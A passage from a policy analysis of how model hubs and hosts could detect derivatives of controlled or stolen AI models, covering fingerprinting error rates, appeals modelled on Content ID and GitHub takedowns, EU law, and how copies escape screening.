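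Comparing weights may identify the model a derivative started from but miss the model whose answers it was trained on. DeepSeek made several smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. For five of these, Wu and colleagues' method ranked the model that had supplied the starting weights among the top two candidates. A platform using this method would trace these models to Alibaba or Meta and could miss that they were also trained on R1's answers.

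Evidence of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, has to come from behaviour, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) treats detecting it as a separate problem. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained two groups of small models for comparison, one on the teacher's written reasoning and the other only on correct answers. They then measured how well a suspect model could predict the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. Chen and Du call the study preliminary, and it covered one teacher and one type of student. An auditor would also have to train comparison models for every teacher on the reference list, which could become expensive.

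Developers can make detection easier by watermarking their models' output. A watermark slightly favours certain word choices in a pattern the developer can recognise, and a student model trained on the text may pick up traces of it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports tests on 1,200 distilled models of 24 designs. At a threshold that should wrongly flag one unrelated model in 1,000, its method caught 45% of the distilled models, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method. At a looser threshold of one in 20, it caught 96–100% in a separate test with several teacher models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in student model to choose the words that will be easiest to detect later, and reports little loss of quality in maths, conversation and programming.

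A developer has to put these marks in the output before anyone copies it, so they are no use for answers it has already given out unmarked. A platform would also need the developer's help to look for them.

Even with a good test, a platform would not always know what to count as a derivative. Cisco's rules on model ancestry treat formal distillation as descent, but not ordinary training on text that another model wrote. Nvidia has used Qwen models to write training data. Chang and colleagues also compared the Nemotron models by behaviour, using a different company's method. Qwen models made up 20.4% of the neighbours of the Nemotron models with Nvidia's own base weights, against 14.9% of that catalogue. In the weight comparison, the same group had been almost exactly at the catalogue's average. Training on Qwen's text could explain the difference, but so could other shared data, and the study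 cannot establish which.

### Which platforms can use which methods

| Platform | File hashes | Weight fingerprints | Questions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Yes, often already stored | Yes | Only after loading the model |
| Inference host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infrastructure provider | Not normally | Not normally | Only if the customer offers the model publicly |

A hub can check hashes for every upload at almost no cost, then sample the weights of files that don't match. If Hugging Face read 200 megabytes from each of its 2.9 million projects, it would read

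2,900,000 × 200 megabytes = 580 terabytes

A 10-gigabit connection could carry that much in five or six days. This figure is rough because many projects hold files smaller than 200 megabytes, while a large mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3 has many more matrices and would probably need much more reading. Bin Adil and Aamir's test took two minutes per model over an ordinary internet connection, so a hub reading from its own storage might be faster.

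Each fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes when compressed, so a full set would take up roughly 4.4 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference collection covers only 37 base models. They left out four others because the developers had published those models only in an older file format that the tool cannot read.

Asking a model questions would take a hub much more work, because it would first have to read each file in full and load it onto suitable machines. For a model with seven billion weights, that means reading about 15 gigabytes, 75 times as much as the sample. A hub would probably do this only for a few doubtful cases.

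An inference host can use all three methods. It already has the files and is running the models, so generating a few thousand one-word answers takes little compute. Questions are more useful to outsiders, such as a regulator or a developer who suspects that a host is serving a stolen model. Shang and colleagues suggest that an owner first compare answers through ordinary access, then ask for the weights through legal channels if the results look suspicious. This would suit notice and takedown, since the owner could do the first step without the host's cooperation.

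An infrastructure provider normally doesn't see the weights of a customer's model or the answers it gives, so it can use these methods only if the customer hands over the model or offers it as a public service. If the service is public, anyone else could run the same test.

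## How many innocent models would be flagged, and what should follow a match?

A hub that compared every upload with a reference list would probably flag more innocent models than controlled ones unless its test almost never made mistakes. Controlled models are likely to be very rare among nearly three million projects, so even a small error rate would produce many false matches. The harm from these depends on what the hub does after a match. Asking an uploader a question does little harm compared with deleting a model that a hundred companies rely on.

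### Why a small error rate produces many false flags

Imagine that 100 of the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face contain derivatives of controlled models, and that the hub's test finds 90% of them. The 100 is only a convenient figure, since nobody knows the real one. The test flags 90 true derivatives, and it also flags some of the other 2,899,900 repositories by mistake, so

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + false-positive rate × 2,899,900)

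| False-positive rate | Innocent models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 2,900 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 290 | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 29 | 76% |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 97% |

If the site hosted 100 derivatives, a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 33 models for every real derivative it found. With only 10 derivatives, the precision of even the one-in-a-million test would drop to 76%. If there were none, as is probably the case today for most closed models that a government might list, every flag would be false.

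The 90–95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues reported would therefore not carry over to a hub. True derivatives were common in their first benchmark because every suspect descended from one of ten base models, whereas only one in 29,000 models on the imagined hub is a true derivative.

When Li and colleagues repeated that test, it wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, or about 0.04%. Across the whole site, that rate would produce about 1,200 false flags against 91 true ones, so about 7% of flags would be correct. But the rate is based on a single error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001% to 0.23%, or from about 30 false flags to 6,700. The published results therefore can't show whether most flags would be correct.

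To be 95% confident that a test errs less than once in a million, testers would need about three million independent comparisons with no errors. Bin Adil and Aamir had 107. Comparing 2,500 unrelated models with one another would give more than three million pairs, but the pairs would not be independent because each model would appear in many of them. The testers would also have to know that the models were unrelated, which is difficult on a site where most models have no documented parent.

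The real number of false flags could be lower or higher than the table suggests. The modelDNA tool rules out a match between models with different numbers of layers, so most image models and small language models could never match a large language model. If only a tenth of repositories could match, a false-flag rate of 0.1% among them would give 290 false flags. But if the rate applies to each comparison, a list of twenty models gives every upload twenty chances of a false match, and the total could reach 58,000.

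Reviewers could manage the flags from new uploads. At 4,400 uploads a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would see about 31 false flags and one true derivative a week. The first search of the existing collection would be harder. If each of its 2,900 false flags took half a day to review, one person would need more than six years to clear them.

### Running a second test

A hub can improve its precision by running a different test on the flagged models and acting only when both tests agree. If the second test has the same 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will wrongly confirm about three of the 2,900 false flags. It will also confirm 81 of the 90 true derivatives, so precision rises from 3% to 97%. Together, the two tests would have a false-positive rate of one in a million, but they would miss nine more derivatives than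 the first test alone.

Mistakes usually aren't random, though, and whatever causes one test to flag an innocent model may cause another to flag it too. If the second test repeated just 1% of the first test's mistakes, 29 false flags would remain and precision would be 74%. Precision would fall to 22% if it repeated 10% of them, and to 5% if it repeated half.

The four measurements in modelDNA all come from the same weights, so they aren't four independent tests. Comparing models' answers adds a different kind of evidence. It may wrongly flag a separate model trained on similar texts, but a weight comparison would then clear that model. A lawful relative of a controlled model, such as another fine-tune of the same public parent, will match on both tests, so running both would only make the hub more confident in a wrong conclusion.

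To judge a flagged model, the hub needs evidence other than similarity. A developer who trained a model can usually show the code, saved versions from different stages of training, and the computing bills. Someone hiding a stolen model could forge some of this, but an honest developer would often already have it.

### Who would be caught

A more accurate test would help only some of the people whose models a hub flagged.

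| Whose model | Why it matches | What would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who trained from scratch | Chance, or similar design and data | A different test, or training records |
| Someone who fine-tuned a public model that a controlled model also descends from | Both descend from the same public model | A test of which model came first, and a list of lawful ancestors |
| Someone who reused a public component | The controlled model contains the same component | Leaving public components out of the fingerprint |
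| A licensee or approved researcher | The model really is a derivative | A record of the permission |

Models that reproduce a well-known design from scratch are at obvious risk of being wrongly flagged. OpenLLaMA's makers trained it independently, with weights of the same shapes as those in Meta's Llama, and Bin Adil and Aamir included it among their reference models as a deliberately hard case. Their tool did well with such cases. But their count of possible errors excluded matches to the wrong parent within the right family, such as naming Mistral 7B version 0.3 as the parent of a model built on version 0.1. They reasoned that the models do share a lineage, so counting such a match as an error would penalise the tool for being right. That is fair for a tool that traces families, but a hub deciding whether to block an upload would have to count the match as an error if only one of the two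 versions were on its list.

Reused components are a milder problem. Developers often take a model's image-processing part from an earlier public model. If a controlled model contains such a part, comparing file chunks will link it to every other model that uses the same part. The list keeper could avoid this by checking each new fingerprint against well-known public models and deleting whatever they share.

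The licensee's match is correct, so improving the test will not prevent it, and the precision figures above count it as a success. If licensees held 60 of the 90 derivatives that the one-in-a-million test found, only 30 of the 93 flagged models would be unlawful, even though 97% of the flags were correct. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, which explains how the code-hosting site handles copyright complaints, gives the example of a company that licenses its source code to trusted partners and should check those licences before sending a notice. A government that kept a reference list could likewise check its own licence records before acting on a match.

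False flags would also come in clusters. If a test mistook a popular base model for a controlled one, it would probably also flag the thousands of fine-tunes made from it. A wrong fingerprint on the list would have the same effect. YouTube has warned that one invalid Content ID reference file "can impact thousands of videos and users", while a removal request on its web form affects one video or a handful, according to TorrentFreak's *Fewer Rightsholders Use YouTube Content ID But They Flag More Content* (2022).

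### What happens when people dispute Content ID claims

YouTube's Content ID has a long public record of disputes over automatic copyright matches. In 2025 it produced 2,502,941,368 claims, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders won 67% of the disputes, about 8.7 million claims. Those who lost and appealed to YouTube won 75% of the time. In 10,698 cases neither side gave way, so YouTube restored the video and left the copyright owner to sue, which fewer than 1% did.

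We can't conclude that Content ID is 99.5% accurate, partly because an uploader can win a dispute even when the match was correct. YouTube explained in its report for the second half of 2023 that uploaders win because the claimant releases the claim or does not reply in time. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claimant has 30 days to reply before the claim expires. Some owners may have decided that a correct claim was not worth defending.

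Undisputed claims are even harder to interpret, because an uploader with a good objection may well decide that a dispute isn't worth the trouble. Most claims only divert advertising revenue, and many uploaders earn little or none. A claim also doesn't usually affect the rest of the channel, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. If the uploader does dispute it, the claimant is the first to review the objection. When YouTube released its first figures in 2021, EFF objected that uploaders can't protest by leaving, because YouTube is "the only game in town".

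People object more often when a complaint takes down their video. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of removals that owners had requested through YouTube's web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of that gap reflects the web form's lower reliability, since YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of its requests to be probable false claims of ownership. But holding or removing a model is much closer to removing a video than to diverting its advertising money, so a hub should expect a higher dispute rate than Content ID's, even with an equally good test.

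Having people do the matching would not necessarily reduce false flags. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that people made by hand that year and 0.54% of the automatic ones, though people may have handled the harder cases.

### The Claude Code takedowns

A platform that treats a shared origin as proof of copying can also disable thousands of innocent projects in response to a complaint. On 31 March 2026 a software engineer discovered that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and users soon copied it to GitHub. The leak did not include any model weights. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project by a user called nirholas and roughly 100 copies of it, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

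The notice reached much further than Anthropic had intended because of how GitHub links projects. When a user copies a project into their own account, GitHub calls the copy a fork and records its connection to the original. Many developers had already lawfully forked Anthropic's official public Claude Code repository. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the leaked copy belonged to the same network of forks, according to *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*, an article on the French site Developpez.

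After a takedown notice from Anthropic, GitHub disabled a fork belonging to a developer called Theo that contained no leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed to one of Claude Code's skills. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that the takedown "was not intentional" (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the notice had affected more repositories than it intended, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). The company withdrew its complaint against everything except one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes more than 8,100 separate requests, but the Developpez article, citing GitHub's records, describes one notice that GitHub applied to about that many repositories.

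Only 97 of the 8,100 disabled repositories (1.2%) were still targets at the end. That share doesn't measure precision, because nobody seems to have published a check of the other 8,000, and some of them may have held leaked code. Still, most of the people affected by the takedown were bystanders.

GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of mistake years earlier. Until 2014 it automatically disabled every fork when it disabled the original. Because forks can differ significantly from their parents, it began to require copyright owners to investigate and name each one, as GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) explains. But its current policy lets it disable an entire network of more than 100 repositories if the copyright owner swears, after reviewing a representative number of forks, that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the parent. This exception probably explains the scale of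 the takedown.

A model hub would face the same temptation if a controlled model belonged to a family with thousands of members, because treating the whole family as suspect would be quicker than examining each one. The hub could at least keep the models it disabled, as GitHub did, so that it could restore them.

### From a match to a decision

A reasonable procedure would begin with a stricter threshold than a general-purpose tool uses. modelDNA reports a match at a probability of 0.90, but Bin Adil and Aamir caution that they have validated its rankings better than its probabilities. The probability also doesn't account for how rare derivatives are on a hub. If one model in 29,000 is a derivative, a 90% chance of descent requires evidence that a derivative is about 260,000 times more likely to produce than an unrelated model. An exact file hash match easily meets that standard. A weight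 comparison alone may not, so the hub should run a second test before asking anyone to review the match.

The reviewer would then have to decide whether the match is real, which model came first, whether the law covers this kind of derivative, and whether the uploader has permission. GitHub's technical and legal experts do a similar review when a user complains that a project breaks technical locks on copyrighted material. GitHub tries to contact the project's owner before it disables anything, and it leaves the project up if the experts cannot tell whether the claim is valid.

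The hub could respond to different kinds of evidence in different ways.

| Evidence | During the review | If the reviewer confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of stolen weights | Hold | Remove, and keep a copy for investigators |
| Strong match, and the uploader has permission | Leave available to permitted users | Restrict to those users |
| Strong match, and no permission on record | Hold a new upload, leave an old one up | Restrict or remove |
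| Weak match | Leave up | Label, or do nothing |

A label tells users where a model probably came from without stopping anyone from downloading it. Its wording matters because it can damage the uploader's reputation. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that the weights are statistically consistent with descent from a given model, and it shows the scores of unrelated models next to the result. A hub should probably add a label only after a person has reviewed the match. It makes sense to restrict a model to named users if its weights are licensed and to remove it if they are stolen.

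However the hub responds to a match, the uploader needs to know which listed model matched, which test found the match, and how the score compares with ordinary scores. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool so that anyone can repeat a comparison. If a list of secret models were that open, thieves could use it to check whether altered copies still match. The hub could instead give the details to an independent examiner, who would rerun the test in confidence.

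Deadlines determine who is harmed by delay. If a complaint covers only part of a project, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to fix it, and offers one more day to an owner who missed the message. If the complainant is then silent for more than two weeks after the fix, GitHub treats the complaint as withdrawn. YouTube's claims likewise lapse after 30 days of silence from the claimant. A hub could release a held model after, say, five working days unless the list keeper had confirmed the match. It shouldn't release an exact copy of stolen weights, however, and the sensible step after the deadline would be to seek a court order.

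Uploaders also need a way to appeal to someone other than the list keeper. Content ID sends a dispute to the claimant first, and three-quarters of the uploaders who continued after a rejection in 2025 won, which suggests that claimants are poor judges of their own claims. Those uploaders presumably had the strongest cases, so the figure is weaker evidence about rejected disputes in general. If a government keeps the list, the final appeal would have to be to a court.

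After a successful appeal, the hub should restore the model at the same address, with its version history, so that software that downloads it automatically works again. It should also tell other users that the flag was mistaken. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a company may withdraw its model and retrain from a clean parent if it learns that the model descends from a problematic one, and a company that did this because of the flag will want to know.

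To judge any of this, the public would need error counts, such as how many models the hub flagged, held, cleared on review and restored on appeal, with separate totals for each test. GitHub posts the legal notices it receives with personal details removed, which lets outsiders check individual cases. Appeal counts would still miss people who gave up, the same problem that makes Content ID's figures hard to interpret. The hub could address this by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of undisputed matches. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of undisputed matches were wrong.

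### Whether to hold a model during the review

Holding every flagged model makes sense only if the harm this prevents is greater than the harm it does to innocent uploaders. Let H be the average harm that the hub prevents by holding a true derivative until the review ends, and C the average cost of holding an innocent model for the same time. With 90 true flags and 2,900 false ones, holding is worthwhile if

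90 × H > 2,900 × C

so H must be at least 32 times C. With the one-in-a-million test, there are only about three false flags, and holding is worthwhile even if H is a thirtieth of C.

H and C also depend on how long the model has been available. Nobody relies on a new file yet, so a two-day hold does its maker little harm unless they have timed the release to go with a paper or product. But no download of a stolen model can be undone. H may therefore be hundreds of times C for a new upload, which would justify a hold even if the test is mediocre.

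Nearly the opposite is true of a model that has been on the site for a year. People who wanted a copy have probably taken one, so a hold would prevent little further harm, and it could break products that load the file from the hub each time they start. The hub would do better to leave the model up while somebody reviews the match. But it should hold an exact copy of stolen weights however old the file is, since hardly any lawful product would depend on it.

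In doubtful cases, the best choice may be a partial hold. The hub could refuse new downloads but keep the model's page and discussions open and let existing users continue. YouTube already varies its response by type of video. It blocks a Short of one to three minutes while a copyright claim on it is active, even if the copyright owner wanted only the advertising revenue, but it leaves up most other videos when the copyright owner makes that choice.

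### What EU law requires of upload filters

The EU's Court of Justice has considered when a filter that might block lawful uploads is acceptable. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they meet several conditions, including making their best efforts to get permission and to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the court to annul the duties to block uploads, arguing that they would force platforms to use filters that suppressed lawful speech.

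The Court rejected the challenge in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), case C-401/19. As EFF explains, the judges agreed with Poland that platforms would in practice need automatic recognition tools and that these interfere with users' freedom of expression. They still upheld Article 17 because it contains safeguards against blocking lawful material.

The Court of Justice of the EU says in its press release that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it could block lawful uploads. CR International's *Court of Justice of the EU* notes that countries must also let users upload parody and pastiche, and that platforms must tell users they may do so. The directive also requires platforms to have a complaints procedure in which a person reviews each decision to block or remove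 an upload.

The Court did not give a maximum error rate. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the judges also declined to set criteria for when a platform must presume an upload lawful, although the Court's Advocate General had suggested some. The Court did say that a platform should not have to assess the content independently to decide whether to block it.

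The judgment concerns copyright and would not directly govern a list of controlled models. The directive also exempts platforms for developing and sharing open-source software, and a model hub might claim that exemption. But if an EU law required hubs to screen models, and courts treated publishing weights as expression, opponents would surely cite the case. It would be hard to argue that a filter distinguished adequately between lawful and unlawful models if it automatically blocked 2,900 lawful ones to stop 90 unlawful ones. The same test would be easier to defend if the hub used it only to choose which models a person should examine.

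The rule about independent assessment would matter even with a much better test. A hub can confirm that an upload is identical to a listed file without knowing anything else about it, but it would have to investigate to decide whether a fine-tune descends from a controlled model or from its public parent, or whether the uploader has a licence. By analogy with the copyright case, an EU hub could probably block an exact copy of stolen weights on the list keeper's word, but its legal position would be weaker if it held a suspected fine-tune, unless the list keeper had supplied evidence that established the model's origin.

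## How much use never passes through a screening platform?

An accurate test and a fair appeals process help only with models that reach a platform that uses them. The share of use that screening catches is roughly

share caught = share passing through screening platforms × recall

If 60% of the use of controlled models and their derivatives passes through screening platforms, and the platforms' test recognises 90% of that use, they catch 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all use. The share caught can't exceed coverage, the share of use that passes through the platforms. Raising the test's recall to 99% would increase the share caught to only 59%, while raising coverage to 80% would increase it to 72% with the original test.

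Average coverage can hide how little screening catches from the people a government worries about most. Suppose 90% of use comes from people who never think about screening, and 95% of their use passes through platforms. The other 10% comes from people who avoid platforms, and only a tenth of their use passes through one. Overall coverage is then 86.5%. If screening detects 90% of the use that passes through platforms, it catches 78% of all use. But it catches only 9% of use by the people who avoid platforms, or less if they also alter their files to defeat the test.

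The result also depends on whether one counts holders of the weights or uses of the model. The payments company Stripe runs open models itself and uses them to answer 50 million requests a day, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Mozilla report. Stripe therefore counts as one holder but 50 million daily uses. A government looking for stolen weights would want to count holders, while one worried about fraud or hacking would care more about uses. Nobody seems to have measured coverage by either count, and the 60% above is only an example.

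### What 61% and a billion downloads measure

Two published figures might seem to fill the gap. A National Law Review article credits Alibaba's Qwen models with a billion downloads and says Chinese models process roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

The 61% figure seems to date from February 2026, when Gülen (2026) reported it in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. According to Aigazine, it comes from Chinese models processing 5.3 trillion of the roughly 8.7 trillion tokens that went to the ten most popular models that week. The law article dates the figure to the middle of the year and doesn't mention that it covers only ten models. Later counts vary. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of 69 trillion tokens, or about half, in the week of 3–9 August. Minevich (2026) put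 their share above 60% the same month in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*.

None of these figures measures coverage. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to companies that run the models, so a host could have screened every token in the total. Putting 61% into the formula would mistake one group's share of hosted traffic for the hosted share of all use.

OpenRouter is also only one route to the hosts. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, distinguishes marketplaces like it from public gateways such as Vercel's and from gateways that companies run behind their own firewalls. Open models accounted for nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel by June 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *中國開源模型超車美國 全球下載占比41%、熱門前六全包*. @IT reports that they processed more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by the middle of the year. These shares are not directly comparable, because one counts requests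 and the other counts tokens, and the two services have different customers. Neither figure includes what companies run internally.

The figure of one billion downloads is already out of date. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942.1 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, but tracks only about 1,500 leading text models. By mid-August, Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 alone, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

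A download in these counts is any request for the model's files, including requests from software. An automatic testing system that fetches a fresh copy every time it runs adds thousands, while a company that fetches the model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's August report, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that search tools use to compare texts, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. That is about seven million downloads a day for a model with 5,156 likes. The true number of Qwen users could therefore be far below a billion. The hub's counts also leave out ModelScope and every copy passed directly from one person to another, so nobody can work out the number of users from the downloads.

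### Ways around the platforms

A model can reach its users by at least six routes that a check at upload would miss.

| Route | Could any platform see the model? |
|---|---|
| Copies already downloaded | Only if the holder uploads one again or gives it to a host |
| Direct file sharing | No |
| Private storage | The storage company could, unless the customer encrypts the files |
| Company servers | No |
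| Personal computers | No, though the program that runs the model could check it |
| Rented machines | The provider normally sees the account and the bill, not the weights |

A hub may not know who has a copy of a model, because most models on Hugging Face can be downloaded without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. In a report on its own site, Hugging Face (2026) found that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a government restricted an open model several months after its release, most of the people who wanted it would therefore already have downloaded it.

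People copy more models when they hear that models might be removed. After Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, bloggers urged users to save the models they cared about while they still could, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. One recommended keeping 4-bit versions to save space, and downloading large models even if the user's computer could not run them yet. Hugging Face's chief executive replied that the site would not disappear. A public announcement that an open model would soon go on a reference list would give people a much stronger reason to download it.

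Private storage can hide stolen weights, but weights can also be stolen from it. In November, Fireworks, which runs and trains open models for customers, disclosed that intruders in its systems had viewed some customers' unfinished model weights, according to Clubic. Requiring hosts to screen models would not remove this risk, because a host has to hold a model at least briefly to screen it.

Restrictions on hosts can lead companies to run models on their own servers. According to @IT's account of the Mozilla report, at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and companies there have banned the service but kept using the models by running the weights on their own systems. The same report found that 79% of developers adding AI features to applications used open models, though this figure does not show where the models ran.

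Once a company has the weights, it also decides which safeguards apply. In a joint paper summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia warn that safeguards run by a model's provider "are no longer universally enforceable" when other organisations hold the weights. They advise companies to check cryptographic signatures that confirm a file is the one its developer published. This check would help an honest company avoid using an altered copy by accident, but someone who knows that the model is stolen would skip it.

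Programs that load models on personal computers could do some screening. Invoke already blocks listed models in the version of its image software that people install themselves. But llama.cpp, the most widely used program for running language models at home, is open source, so anyone could delete a screening check and recompile the program.

There is no count of how much people use models at home. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla's AI blog, argues that OpenRouter's data gives a false impression that small models are in decline, because it cannot include models that people run on their own machines. The growth of GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, is an indirect sign of home use. The number of Hugging Face projects that list it grew 464% in seven months of 2026, against 16% for transformers, the main software library for researchers. Many of those projects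 may have very few users, so this is better evidence of interest than of use.

### The Llama leak

Meta announced its first LLaMA models, for approved researchers only, on 24 February 2023. On 3 March, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. People downloading a file through BitTorrent also send one another the pieces they already have. No company stores the file, so no single takedown notice can remove it everywhere.

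A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which compressed the smallest model enough to run on an ordinary MacBook. Meta's takedown notice to GitHub that month did not affect the copies on BitTorrent.

Developers then found a way to publish derivatives without publishing the weights. The university researchers behind Vicuna, a chatbot they had made by fine-tuning LLaMA, wanted to respect Meta's licence. They released only the difference between their weights and the original ones:

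difference = Vicuna − LLaMA

Anyone who had LLaMA could add the file of weight differences to it at home to recover the derivative model. A hub that looked for copies by comparing weights would have trouble detecting such a file, because a file of small differences probably looks nothing like either model. The hub could catch it by adding each listed model to every suspicious file and testing the result, but somebody would have to think of that in advance.

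The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about screening, since no platform was looking for the weights at the time, but it shows how fast the first copy can get out of reach. A check at upload, even with perfect recall, could not have stopped the link on 4chan, but it could have stopped the converted copies that soon appeared on Hugging Face. Alpaca-LoRA, a popular recipe for fine-tuning on a single graphics card, loaded LLaMA from one of those copies, which was easier than finding and converting the files from BitTorrent.

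### The models that moved from Civitai

In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would ban models that imitate real people. Payment companies had pressured it because people used such models to make sexual images without consent. The site gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. During that time, according to 404 Media, users set up a Discord channel that grew to hundreds of members. They also shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

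Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, collected data on Civitai's models and found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 that imitated real people. They gave 404 Media a list with each model's name, old address and SHA-256 hash. The reporter entered these on the archivists' website and found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

Taken at face value, the two counts imply that about one in ten deleted models reappeared there. Both counts are minimums, and the archivists may have saved the most popular models first, so the share of use that moved could be much higher. Some models presumably survived only on people's own disks, where nobody would count them.

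The archivists gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, and users had to know about the separate website. Renaming a project doesn't change its files' hashes, so a shared hash list would still have identified unaltered copies. These users had moved from one platform to another, so wider screening could have reached them, whereas the people who downloaded LLaMA through BitTorrent had left the platforms altogether.

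### Small fine-tunes and very large models

Screening coverage depends heavily on model size. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, ran Alibaba's 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 on a MacBook Pro from a 17-gigabyte file. His machine had 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops, but he considers 27 billion weights an excellent size for a reasonably good laptop. After the download, nobody but the laptop's owner needs to know the model is there. At the large end, CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) calls Kimi K3 "too large to self-host". CloudRift is a vendor, and its phrase overstates the difficulty for a company with a few servers, but it's about right for a hobbyist.

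The download and OpenRouter data fit this difference. According to The AI Wire, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion for 1%. Lambert and Brand count only text-generating models, and they still attribute about three-quarters of downloads to models with under ten billion weights. They found that Qwen leads in downloads mainly because of its small models, while on OpenRouter the leading open models in January 2026 came from DeepSeek, with 31.1% of the tokens, and Xiaomi, with 27.2%. DeepSeek's most popular models are very large. Part of the contrast arises because automated downloads inflate the totals for small models and OpenRouter doesn't record the use of models that people run at home.

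The following shares are invented, but they show how much size could matter if only inference hosts screened.

| Where the use happens | Small fine-tune | Very large model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference hosts | 20% | 70% |
| Rented machines | 10% | 20% |
| Company servers | 20% | 10% |
| Personal computers | 50% | Almost none |
| Caught at 90% recall | 18% | 63% |

For the small fine-tune, checking uploads to model hubs would probably work better than checking at hosts. If 80% of its users would have downloaded it from hubs that screen, the same test would stop 72% of all its users from getting it there. But if its maker sent it to ten friends, the hub check could be almost useless.

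People can run even very large models privately. The AI Wire reports that GGUF versions now exist of models with up to roughly 2.8 trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K3, so some people at least want to run them outside a data centre. Most of them would get slow answers that way. Rented servers are faster, and the provider normally can't inspect the weights.

### Whether friction is enough

Supporters of screening can accept that copies survive and reply that people will use them less. If a platform refuses a model, some users will look for it elsewhere and some will give up. The share of use that screening prevents is then

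share prevented = coverage × recall × share who give up

With 54% of use caught, screening prevents 27% of all use if half of the people caught give up, and 49% if nine-tenths do. No study seems to have measured how many would.

One reason to expect many to give up is that hidden models are hard to find. Hugging Face reported in March that its 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. By August, according to The AI Wire, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A model hidden under a dull name on a hub, or hosted on a little-known website, will probably also get few downloads. The comparison isn't perfect, since most unpopular models are unpopular because they aren't very good, and people would search for a stolen frontier model.

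Inconvenience also limits use outside platforms. In the survey behind the Mozilla report, 51% of teams that used open models had put them into a finished product, compared with 63% of teams that used closed ones. The gap was one point at small companies (53% against 54%) and 16 points at large ones (57% against 73%). Mozilla blames poor tools and a lack of trust rather than weak models, though developers who had given up on open models also complained about performance. If companies struggle to deploy models that are legal and well documented, they will surely struggle more with one that has no documentation, no updates and no host willing to run it.

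The effect on commercial use is the best supported. In May 2023, two months after the LLaMA leak, MosaicML released MPT-7B, a model the same size as the smallest LLaMA. The company said it had spent about $200,000 on training, and it advertised that businesses could use the model commercially, unlike LLaMA. Any of those businesses could have downloaded LLaMA for free, but Meta's licence was enough to create a market for a lawful substitute without any screening by platforms. This is stronger evidence for legal restrictions than for screening, which would add something mainly by catching businesses that didn't know, or claimed not to know, where their model came from.

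But friction tends to wear off. Once one skilled person has converted a model, compressed it and written instructions, everyone else can use it easily, as llama.cpp and the Civitai archivists showed. Friction also burdens lawful users. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, worries that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict who can publish, according to Clubic, and a rule that only verified members may upload would make publishing harder for independent researchers. If lawful users tired of delays and checks and moved to hubs that didn't screen, coverage would fall as well.

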